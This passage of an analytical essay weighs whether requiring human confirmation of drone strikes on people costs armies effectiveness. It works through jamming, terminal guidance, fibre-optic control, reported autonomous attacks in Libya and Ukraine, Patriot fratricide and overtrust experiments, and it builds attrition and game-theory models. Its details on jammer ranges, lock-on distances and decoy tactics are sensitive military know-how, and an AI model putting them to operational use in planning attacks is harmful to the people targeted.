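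When soldiers stay together, approving a group as one target saves more work than any other remedy. If the 60 soldiers are in six groups of ten, and each group takes 30 seconds to check, six operators can keep up, where checking each soldier separately would take 40. But each soldier then gets three seconds of an operator's attention instead of 20. Group approval suits a mass infantry assault across open ground, where the soldiers' behaviour makes their intentions fairly plain. It helps much less against soldiers who approach in twos and threes, and an enemy who knew that drones attacked people in groups would have good reason to spread out.

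Software could instead rank the possible targets so that operators see the most dangerous ones first. Suppose 60 soldiers appear together and stay in view for 40 seconds, and the army has ten operators. Each operator can make two 20-second decisions, so together they can check 20 soldiers. If 12 of the soldiers are carrying anti-tank missiles, checking in random order would reach about four of them, while a perfect ranking would reach all 12.

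Ranking makes the missed strikes matter less, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work. It also gives software considerable influence over whom the operators consider. A soldier whose missile launcher is hidden under a blanket may be placed at the bottom of the list, where operators never reach a decision. Operators who see only people marked as highly dangerous may also start approving strikes without checking carefully.

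An enemy could exploit ranking with dummies that carry fake weapons. Each dummy would take up 20 seconds of an operator's time, which matters when operators are scarce. But an autonomous drone fooled by a dummy would be wasted on it. If operators could recognise dummies that fooled the software, confirmation would save drones but slow the attack, and whether the army benefited would depend on whether it was shorter of drones or of time.

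### The cases that remain

The objection about numbers still holds for an attack on many people who appear at once, are too scattered to approve as a group, and will soon be out of reach. It also depends on the army having enough drones nearby to attack them all and software good enough to recognise them. For example, a swarm might arrive over an infantry company as it leaves a village on foot and runs for several patches of woodland.

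If ten operators had 40 seconds to confirm strikes on 60 soldiers, the swarm could make at most 20 strikes, while autonomous drones might make 60. Ranking the targets would help the operators choose the most important 20. The army could search the woods for the other 40 later, but by then they might be dug in or firing at its troops. A commander who expected many such chances and could not find another 20 operators would have a strong military argument against the rule.

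A defender could face the same shortage of operators if dozens of soldiers attacked a moving column from several directions at close range. An exception for automatic fire in self-defence at fixed sites would not cover the column. Its troops could still use their own rifles, and its robots could fire automatically at drones, but a robot aiming at a person would have to wait for one of a few busy operators to confirm the strike. The column's commander could lose soldiers during the wait, whereas the swarm commander may lose only a chance to strike.

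## Jammed and broken communication links

Under a confirmation rule, jamming can prevent a strike on a person by stopping the drones from receiving the operator's decision, even if the target is moving slowly. Assigning more operators to the swarm does not solve this problem. Opponents of the rule also argue that requiring operators to stay in contact with the drones gives the enemy someone to find and attack.

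### Why jamming pushed both sides towards autonomy

A jammer drowns out a drone's control or navigation signal by broadcasting stronger radio energy on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) describes two kinds of jammer that Russian forces use. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses contact during its final approach. Larger ones, with their own generators, disrupt links over much wider areas.

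Ukrainian pilots also lose contact when their own side's jammers interfere or a hill or building blocks the signal. Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

Some manufacturers have responded to jamming by improving their drones' radios. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming, so it built a replacement that resists jamming. Shield AI's V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance aircraft, changes frequencies and transmits at higher power. In a 2024 demonstration, it coped with seven jammers at once. It then flew 95 km into contested territory and sent back the position of an air defence battery, which Ukrainian rocket artillery struck. These accounts come from the manufacturers, but they suggest a person can sometimes stay in contact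 with a drone despite heavy jamming.

Small attack drones have to be cheap, however, because most of them fly only once, and the enemy can improve its jammers too. Software that steers the drone without a control signal still works when that signal is jammed. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100.

The danger to operators gave both armies another reason to want autonomy. Scharre points out that electronic warfare equipment can locate drone operators as well as jam their signals, and that attacking operators makes sense because a remotely controlled drone is useless without one.

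A confirmation rule would leave operators exposed, but less so than pilots are now. A pilot steering a drone by radio transmits almost continuously, while an operator who only approves targets could send one short message for each. The operator could also sit well away from the antenna, connected to it by cable. The enemy might still destroy the antenna, and the drones would have to wait until someone set up another.

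### Choosing a target before the link fails

Terminal guidance, which a confirmation rule allows, removes much of the objection, because the drone needs its link only until a person has chosen the target. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems of this kind in Ukraine. If jamming begins during the flight, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches the video feed, recognises a target and locks the drone onto it. The software flies the final approach, even if the link then fails.

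The farther away a drone can lock on to its target, the more jamming it can defeat. According to CSIS, lock-on range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. A portable jammer reaches almost 300 metres, well short of 1 km. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover that kilometre in 50 seconds, and a portable jammer would cut it off from its pilot only for the last 10 to 15. Until then, a suitable design could let the pilot call off the attack if the targeted soldier put up his hands. If a jammer covered the whole kilometre, the pilot could not call off the attack at any point in the approach.

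CSIS also gives the best available figures on how much guidance helps.

| How the drone reaches the target | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Manual control, most small, cheap drones | 10–15% |
| Manual control, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

The study concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its figures imply a wider range. The 70–80% success rate with autonomous navigation is 3.5 to eight times the ordinary rate of 10–20%, and 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate for highly skilled pilots. Guidance therefore helps ordinary pilots more than highly skilled ones. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, so an army can replace lost operators more quickly.

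These rates come from interviews, not recorded trials. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the guidance, and CSIS doesn't report how many missions the figures cover. It also doesn't say whether the failures include drones that jamming brought down before their pilots found a target. If they don't, the 70–80% figure overstates how much of the jamming problem guidance has solved.

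The figures also may not apply to strikes on people. CSIS counts a strike as accurate enough if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", meaning it will probably hit a tank or trench but not a particular part of it. CSIS describes the VGI-9 as most effective against large targets such as tanks and artillery. A soldier running between trees is smaller and easier for the software to lose, and CSIS gives no separate rate for strikes on individuals.

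Even a much smaller improvement would be valuable. If guidance doubled the success rate from 15% to 30%, an army would need half as many drones for the same number of hits. It would keep all of that gain under a confirmation rule, as long as a person had picked each target.

### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone without radio. Radio jamming does not affect the link, and the pilot gives off no control signal for the enemy to trace. The pilot can also watch the target until impact and steer away from someone who surrenders, which terminal guidance may not allow once a radio-controlled drone loses its link.

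Robotics Press reports that a Russian fibre-optic drone, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, destroyed a Ukrainian BM-21 rocket launcher. This kind of drone can also strike soldiers, and because a person flies it, the strike would satisfy a confirmation rule.

The spool's length limits the drone's range, though, and its weight leaves less capacity for explosives. The fibre can also snag or break. Fibre works well with onboard guidance, because a pilot can choose a target over the fibre and let the guidance finish the attack if the fibre snaps. But each drone flown this way needs a pilot for most of its flight, so fibre does little to relieve a shortage of operators.

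### Searching for people out of contact

With terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable, a person still has to see the target. A confirmation rule would forbid an army from sending a drone to find and attack people while out of contact with its operator, even if a commander had approved such attacks in the area in advance. Drone makers and investigators have claimed that drones have already attacked people this way, but the evidence is thin.

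The best-known claim concerns Libya in 2020, where forces loyal to the UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), these forces "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating troops using remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or specify whether aircraft or autonomous weapons carried out each attack.

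Some coverage claimed more than the panel did. A news article reproduced by Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies the phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, the phrase comes directly after a reference to Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and seems to describe them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people.

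In the article Rešlová reproduces, one expert, Zachary Kallenborn, thought the panel strongly implied that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to pick its targets. Another, Jack McDonald of King's College London, said the drone could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. Missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it harder to tell which weapons caused any deaths.

Turkey denies the claim. A Turkish official named Demir, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said the technology would allow autonomous attacks but Turkish forces do not carry them out. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said an operator must press a button to attack and can cancel the attack, according to The EurAsian Times. Both had an interest in denying the claim, but the panel published nothing that proves them wrong.

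The evidence from Libya is better on jamming than on autonomy. The panel reported that a Turkish electronic warfare system neutralised Haftar's combat and reconnaissance drones, which supports the objectors' fear of depending on a radio link. The panel also attributed the government side's success to a combination of air defences, artillery, surveillance and drones, so nobody can tell how much autonomous search contributed.

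The maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout said in 2023 that the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but Scharre notes that nobody has independently verified this. Scharre describes the drone as deciding whom to kill, but The Decoder reports that it attacked only objects such as tanks, with no confirmed casualties. A rule requiring human confirmation of strikes on people would not cover such attacks. A company spokesperson acknowledged that the drone was less reliable without a human operator, according to DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine*. In Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*, the Ukrainian defence ministry describes a different use, in which the Scout finds targets and passes their coordinates to separate attack drones.

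The most direct claim that autonomous drones have attacked people became public in June 2026. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said ten drones had searched for and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports that the drones also destroyed a truck. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed Kokhanovskyy's claim. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, reports that the drones searched within a defined area and that nobody could watch them or stop an attack once they had begun. If so, the strikes had only advance approval, which would clearly breach a confirmation rule.

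Nobody saw the attacks, and AI Directory reports that there was no video. It reports that pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and that the team concluded its autonomous drones had killed them. That may be right, but soldiers die of many causes at a heavily contested front, and finding the bodies does not establish whether the software had aimed at the men or at the truck.

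Even if the account is true, it is poor evidence of military value. The reported hits were a couple of soldiers and a truck, at most about three targets for ten drones, which is no better than the lower end of what CSIS reports for highly skilled pilots. It also falls short of Kokhanovskyy's claim, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead." There may have been more hits that nobody found, but a commander needs to know what a strike has achieved. Investigators could face a similar problem, according to Small Wars Journal, because a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log to show what it attacked.

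Other recent reports mostly describe what drones can do rather than particular attacks. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, some developers acknowledge that their systems can already attack soldiers without human input, though many keep a person to designate the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that existing autonomy consists of automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found in August that drone autonomy still needed significant pilot involvement. That month, the New York Times reported on the fully AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians, but AI guidance does not by itself mean that software chose the victims.

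### What the rule would give up

How much an army would lose by giving up these searches depends on how often its drones lose contact before anyone has chosen a target. Suppose it sends 100 drones against infantry, and 70% of those whose operators pick a target in time hit it, which is the lower end of the CSIS range. Suppose also that 40% of the drones that lose contact before then could find and hit an enemy soldier by themselves. The 40% is a guess, since nobody has published a success rate for autonomous searches.

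| Drones cut off before a person picks a target | Hits under the rule | Extra hits from autonomous search | Share of all possible hits lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 63 | 4 | 6% |
| 30 of 100 | 49 | 12 | 20% |
| 80 of 100 | 14 | 32 | 70% |

The loss is smaller if the software is worse. With a success rate of 10% instead of 40%, the rule would reduce hits by 6% in the middle row and 36% in the bottom row. A fair success rate would also not count attacks on civilians, wounded soldiers or the army's own troops as successes.

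The table overstates the loss if the army has other ways to attack the same people. An operator can pick a known trench or dugout before launch, and a drone that navigates by camera can fly there without a link, much as an artillery crew fires at a map position. CSIS describes Ukrainian long-range drones that cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border, navigating by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. These drones attack targets such as refineries and airfields, but the same method would work against soldiers who stayed in one position.

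Distance also limits how much the rule would reduce military effectiveness. Troops far behind the front often travel in vehicles, and a drone out of contact could still attack military trucks without confirmation. Near the front, where more soldiers are on foot, a drone is more likely to be within reach of a fibre or short radio link. The rule matters most for soldiers who are on foot, beyond the reach of any link, and in positions nobody knew before launch. That group would grow if drone attacks on vehicles led more soldiers to travel on foot.

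A drone that loses contact while looking for such soldiers can do one of three things. It can keep flying without attacking, which causes only a short delay if it soon leaves the jammed area but wastes its battery if it doesn't. It can return to its own side, which saves the drone but brings an armed weapon back towards friendly troops. Or it can search for objects instead, such as vehicles and the jammer. This is often the best choice, but it won't help a unit that immediately faces thirty soldiers approaching through a wood.

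Objectors can answer that jamming is worst when troops most need help. An enemy who plans an assault will bring up jammers to protect it, and the defenders may lose their links just as the infantry advances. An average over a whole campaign would not show this. Suppose an army flies 900 missions under the conditions in the table's top row and 100 during a major assault under those in the bottom row. The rule reduces the army's hits by about 10% overall but by 70% during the assault, when losing a position may matter more than anything on the quieter days.

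Defenders in prepared positions can reduce this loss. They can lay cables to several antennas, keep fibre-optic drones ready and lock onto attackers who are still outside the worst jamming. Soldiers who are surrounded or have just taken new ground have had no time to prepare, so they would depend much more on drones that work without an operator.

Autonomous search also becomes more dangerous in some of these situations. Once attackers have entered a trench, the two sides may be a few metres apart, and CSIS reports that fog, darkness, camouflage and buildings can confuse target recognition. Few commanders would release drones to attack any soldier the drones found there. The objectors' case is strongest for the open ground in front of a defended line, when the commander knows that the enemy is crossing it on foot and that no civilians or friendly patrols are there. Drones that needed no link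 could keep attacking there after the jamming began. Under a confirmation rule, the defenders could only attack targets they had already chosen or use their fibre-optic drones and other weapons.

Commanders in that position might not wait for permission. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that American forces could gradually come to treat removing the human as a practical necessity, and calls for the Pentagon to specify in advance when commanders may do so. A confirmation rule would prohibit them from ever doing so for strikes on people.

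## Whether the human check improves or harms military results

Some of the strikes that a confirmation rule would prevent would have hit decoys or the army's own soldiers. An operator who refuses such a strike saves munitions or lives, and a fair assessment has to weigh those savings against the useful strikes lost. Critics who cite speed, numbers and jamming leave the savings out because they assume that every lost strike was worth making.

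### What a refused strike can save

A drone searching for enemy soldiers may find friendly soldiers instead. Its operator may know things its sensors cannot detect, such as that two units changed places an hour ago or that a patrol is late returning. Refusing one mistaken strike can save several soldiers. It also keeps the drones in use, because troops who fear their own side's drones will press commanders to ground them.

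Striking a dummy wastes a munition but kills no one. Suppose a swarm's software proposes 100 strikes and 30 of the targets are dummies. Operators who recognise half of the dummies save 15 drones. If the confirmation delay loses 6% of the 70 genuine strikes, the army gives up about four hits, which is worthwhile if it is short of drones. If soldiers are dashing between houses and the delay loses 49%, the army gives up about 34 hits to save the same 15 drones, which is not worthwhile. The operator also has to be better than the software at spotting dummies. An operator who has watched a figure sit motionless in the rain for an hour may be, but one who gets a single blurred thermal image of a heated mannequin probably isn't.

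Killing civilians by mistake can turn local people against an army and make it lose informants and allies. Many American officers treat this as a military problem as well as a moral one. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders about cutting a programme meant to reduce civilian harm. They all wanted to keep it, and several senior officers tried to persuade him that it was useful and did not distract from fighting. He gutted it anyway, though the Pentagon has since considered restoring part of it. The poll records what commanders believe and does not measure how much a wrongful death harms a campaign, and the programme was not a rule about approving strikes. Still, these commanders are responsible for winning wars, and they did not think care over targets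 was a hindrance.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American. The dead included Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the shootdowns as a warning about automated weapons. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and its pilot bombed a radar in response.

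The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to passages quoted by MIT Technology Review. SpaceNews reports that the board concluded the Patriots had too much autonomy and the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

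The panel also blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which the military already knew performed very poorly. Another problem was that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly flights and could have told them to hold fire. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), for 12 years the crews had trained mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and they had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

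A confirmation rule for strikes on people would not have covered these incidents, because the Patriots were firing at what their software had classified as missiles or enemy aircraft. The incidents are still the best evidence here of how a human check fails. People were at the consoles, but they had learned to trust the software and had no other information to check it against. Giving them an approval button without changing either of those things might have achieved little. A working data link to the radar planes would have given them a reason to refuse.

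The panel also accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. Using that design was a mistake in a war with hundreds of friendly aircraft flying and few incoming missiles. Under those conditions, even a small error rate endangers friendly pilots, and waiting does little harm.

### A Ranger platoon in the mountains

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may suit the open sea, high altitude and orderly airspace, but not close combat on the ground. The sky is fairly empty, and objects in it behave predictably. A street in wartime is full of rubble, burned-out cars and frightened people, and the enemy is trying to blend in. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In Ramos's view, a soldier can work out what the child is doing, while software only matches the scene against statistical patterns.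 He argues that more data will not give software that ability.

His main example is his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Smoke from burning ammunition was drifting along the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

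This case does not clearly support human judgement, because Ramos was doing almost exactly what a confirmation rule asks of an operator. Other people proposed a target, and he wrongly approved it. He acknowledges that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he objects only to letting the machine make the decision.

Ramos's account shows that a useful check needs a separate source of information. All his sources pointed the same way, so another person looking at the same reports would probably have approved the shot too. If a person and a software system each miss one wrong target in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If the same smoke obscures the view of both, they may both miss nearly one in five. A system that tracked every friendly soldier's position could have warned Ramos, and a confirmation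 rule would allow such a system to block a shot that a person had approved.

Ramos's contrast between the sky and the streets also leaves out the emptied stretches of the front line where autonomous weapons would be most useful against people. His argument is weakest there because those areas, though less orderly than the open sea, are far simpler than a town.

### Tired, frightened and biased

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. Bias, anger and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually obey the laws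 of war better than soldiers do.

His critics doubt the evidence about the machines. Schwarz and Renic traced two of his accuracy figures to company publicity. One, of about 95%, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will outperform people "an article of faith". Bo argues that accuracy in a test is weak evidence of how software will perform in new circumstances, and that it can't be compared with human accuracy without statistics on human targeting errors.

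Even if the 95% figure is true, the share of proposed strikes that are mistaken depends on how many of the people being classified are fighters. Suppose 1,000 people pass in front of a drone in a town, 20 of them are fighters, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It picks out 19 fighters and 49 other people, so 72% of its proposed strikes are mistakes. If 980 of the 1,000 were fighters, as might happen on a battlefield, the same software would propose 931 correct strikes and one mistaken one. A human check could therefore be worth a great deal in the town and very little on the battlefield.

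In his 2025 reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that some situations need human judgement. But he points out that the objections about bias and testing apply to soldiers too. No exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of being killed, while a machine feels no fear and can train without rest. He also argues that much of the law depends on visible behaviour, such as raised hands, which software could learn to recognise. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and would make the state that wants to use it prove this.

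Heller and Ramos are surprisingly close on where that might happen. Heller thinks machines may do better than people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or "perhaps never" happen. They disagree about whether the limit is permanent. If Heller is right, a confirmation rule that helps an army now could hurt it later, which is a reason to review the rule as the software improves.

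His case against human soldiers also applies less well to the operators a confirmation rule would require, because much of it concerns people in mortal danger. An operator in a bunker ten kilometres from the trench is safer than Ramos was on his ridge, and can let a doubtful target go with less personal risk. The operator may still be tired, bored or prejudiced, and sees the battlefield through a narrow camera. Comparing frightened riflemen with software therefore doesn't show whether such an operator would do better than the software.

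### Approval without judgement

If an operator trusts the software too much, confirmation can delay strikes without changing the machine's decisions. Schwarz and Renic describe people approving as many as 80 suggested targets in an hour, in a "rapid staccato" of clicks on "Accept". At that rate, an operator has 45 seconds for each target, which may be enough to see whether a man is holding a rifle but is not enough to find out whose side he is on if the software has got that wrong.

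Experiments suggest that overtrust in machines, as well as haste, can weaken the human check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers a simulated drone task. The volunteers saw brief images, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers were not trained operators and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an army. The result is still worrying because the volunteers had made up their own minds before the robot responded. An operator who sees a target only after software has labelled it "enemy" may defer even more readily.

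Mysyshyn also had doubts about the approval button that went beyond speed. According to Oliverio, she said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation, though this is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

Some remedies take little time. The screen could hide the software's assessment until the operator has recorded a judgement, although Holbrook's volunteers recorded theirs first and still deferred to the software. It could also show the operator information the software did not use, such as the planned routes of friendly patrols. Commanders could stop treating every refusal as a lost strike, since an operator who gets into trouble for refusing strikes will soon approve all of them.

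### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), American forces believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and their intelligence was out of date.

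The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019 with a digital tool that had no connection to the military's official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The target-development software carried warnings to do so. Three sources told CNN that people ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

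The role of AI, including the Maven targeting system, is unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other technical tools were to blame. As of mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). These accounts do not cover what the people who approved the strike looked at, or for how long.

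Minab is poor evidence that autonomous weapons kill civilians, since nothing in the reporting suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself. A confirmation rule for strikes on people would not have covered the strike, because the intended target was a building. If the reports are right, human review failed because it relied on an old record, and another 20 seconds with the same record would not have helped. Checking recent imagery might have revealed the error, and reviewers could have done that days before the war without delaying the missile.

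It is hard to isolate how much the mistake harmed the military effort. O'Connor reports that American support for the war has plunged, but the war has gone badly in many ways and the school is only one of them. A more direct harm is that commanders did not receive lessons from the mistake. CNN's sources said that Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers, even though it could have helped those still ordering strikes avoid similar errors.

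### When confirmation pays

Confirmation pays militarily when the mistakes it prevents cost more than the good strikes it loses. Let *e* be the share of proposed strikes that are mistakes and *q* the share of those mistakes that operators catch. Let *L* be the share of good strikes lost to delay, broken links and wrong refusals. Finally, let *K* be the cost of one mistaken strike, including the wasted munition, divided by the value of one good strike. Confirmation pays if

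*e* × *q* × *K* > (1 − *e*) × *L*.

The check is therefore worth having when *K* is at least (1 − *e*) × *L* ÷ (*e* × *q*). The values of *L* below come from the earlier model of engagement windows and do not account for jamming. The values of *e* and *q* are guesses.

| Situation | Mistaken proposals (*e*) | Mistakes caught (*q*) | Good strikes lost (*L*) | Confirmation pays if one mistake costs more than |
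|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village, one-minute check | 10% | 60% | 18% | 2.7 good strikes |
| Village, 20-second check | 10% | 15% | 6% | 3.6 good strikes |
| Emptied front, one-minute check | 1% | 60% | 18% | 30 good strikes |
| Emptied front, soldiers dashing between cover, 20-second check | 1% | 15% | 49% | 323 good strikes |

In the village, killing one friendly squad could easily do more military harm than losing three good strikes. On the emptied front, where soldiers dash between cover, almost no ordinary mistake would be serious enough to justify the check on military grounds alone. In the two village rows, the slower check loses three times as many good strikes but catches four times as many mistakes, so a slower check can be the better choice.

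None of the four terms has a published value for weapons that search for people in combat. Armies have not released the records needed to calculate *L*. Company accuracy figures are a poor guide to *e* because they come from much easier settings. Experiments such as Holbrook's provide evidence about *q*, but they tested volunteers. Armies can count their own dead and their wasted munitions, which gives them part of *K*, but the damage that a wrongful death does to a campaign is much harder to measure.

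The easiest term to measure is *q*. An army could slip false targets, such as its own patrols, medics and dummies, into the video that operators review in training, and count how many they refuse. Varying the time allowed would also show whether operators catch more mistakes in a minute than in 20 seconds.

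## Facing adversaries that do not follow the rule

An army that gains from checking its targets may still face an enemy that doesn't check. Robert Work, who as US deputy defense secretary helped bring AI into the American military, asked how the United States should respond if competitors adopted "Terminators" that decided badly but faster. Scharre, who quoted the question to 80,000 Hours, sees a risk of an arms race in speed, with armies automating decisions they would rather leave to people. He writes in his 2024 essay that faster machines could in theory give people more time to think, but he expects each side to use them to keep pace with the other.

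That argument is about autonomy in general. A country with a confirmation rule could still match its rivals' automation against missiles, drones and vehicles. The rule's effect on military effectiveness depends on how much an enemy gains by letting machines attack people without human approval, and whether the country would do better by doing the same.

### A game between two armies

Suppose two equally strong armies are at war, and each can keep the confirmation rule or drop it. An army that drops it gains *G* from extra strikes on enemy soldiers, and its enemy loses the same amount. It also loses *M* through mistakes that an operator would have caught. If both armies drop the rule, their gains cancel out, but each still loses *M*. Each also loses a further *R*, because more soldiers die on both sides and fewer try to surrender to weapons that might kill them anyway.

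Taking the situation in which both keep the rule as zero, one army's results are:

| | Enemy keeps the rule | Enemy drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Army keeps the rule | 0 | −*G* |
| Army drops the rule | *G* − *M* | −*M* − *R* |

If the enemy keeps the rule, the army does better by dropping it when *G* is greater than *M*. If the enemy has already dropped it, the army does better by dropping it only when *G* is greater than *M* + *R*. The competitive argument is strongest when both conditions hold, because the army then does better without the rule whatever its enemy does. In game theory, dropping the rule is then said to dominate keeping it. An example with invented numbers shows how easily the better choice can change.

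| Case | *G* | *M* | *R* | Benefit of dropping if the enemy keeps the rule | Benefit of dropping if the enemy drops it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage | 3 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +1 | Drop it |
| Small advantage | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Keep it |
| Costly race | 3 | 1 | 4 | +2 | −2 | Do the opposite of the enemy |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each army drops the rule and ends up at −2, although both would have been at zero if they had kept it. In the middle row, an army should keep the rule even against an enemy that ignores it, because without the rule it would lose more from its own mistakes than it gained.

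In the bottom row, both armies lose so much from a race that if one drops the rule, the other should still keep it. But mutual restraint is not stable, because each army would prefer to be the only one without the rule. An army might even announce that it had dropped the rule for good, hoping its enemy would keep it.

The bottom row is probably the least realistic for strikes on people. The worst shared danger Scharre describes to 80,000 Hours is a "flash war", in which machines on both sides escalate faster than anyone can stop them, much as trading software has caused sudden market crashes. Missiles, aircraft and cyberattacks would cause most of that danger, and a rule limited to human targets would do little about them. The dispute is therefore mainly over whether the top or the middle row is more accurate, which depends on the size of *G*.

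### How large the handicap might be

Suppose 60% of an army's strikes are on people, and the rule prevents 6% of those, as in the earlier example of soldiers in a trench. The army's total strikes then fall by 60% × 6%, or about 4%. If the rule prevents 49% of strikes on people, as with soldiers dashing between houses, the total falls by about 29%. These figures are illustrative. The total reduction depends as much on the share of strikes that are on people as on the percentage of those strikes the rule prevents.

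| Share of strikes that are on people | Fall in total strikes at a 6% loss | At a 49% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | 44% |

Jamming would add to the loss. In one of the earlier examples, an army under the rule lost a fifth of its possible hits on infantry to jamming. Together with the 6% lost to delay, this would reduce the army's strikes on people by about 25% and its total strikes by about 15%.

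An army could try to make up the difference with more drones. If each drone achieves 4% less, the army needs about 4% more of them for the same total, which most armies could probably afford. If each achieves 29% less, it needs about 42% more, and operators to approve their strikes.

A simple model of attrition, published in 1916 by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, gives a sense of how much such a handicap could matter in battle. In the model, each side's losses depend on how many enemy weapons are still firing and how often each one hits. Under Lanchester's square law, two forces are evenly matched when the hit rate multiplied by the square of the number of weapons is the same for both. An army whose hit rate is 4% lower than its enemy's therefore needs only about 2% more weapons to match it, while an army whose hit rate is 29% lower needs about 19% more.

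The same model also supports the objectors. If two forces of equal size fight to the finish, the side with the 4% handicap loses all its weapons, while the enemy keeps 19% of its own. With the 29% handicap, the enemy keeps 54%. Real forces are rarely so evenly matched and seldom fight to the last weapon, so other differences could easily outweigh a 4% handicap. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, working out how best to use a technology has mattered more than having it first. Better tactics could plausibly make up for a 4% handicap, but an army would be unwise to count on them to overcome one of 29%.

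Scharre is inconsistent about the value of these weapons. He writes that the harm from autonomous weapons that target people far exceeds their military value. He also writes, more defensibly, that the harms and value of autonomous weapons are both unknown because nobody has fully developed them, and that governments are reluctant to give them up for that reason.

### What is known about Russia and China

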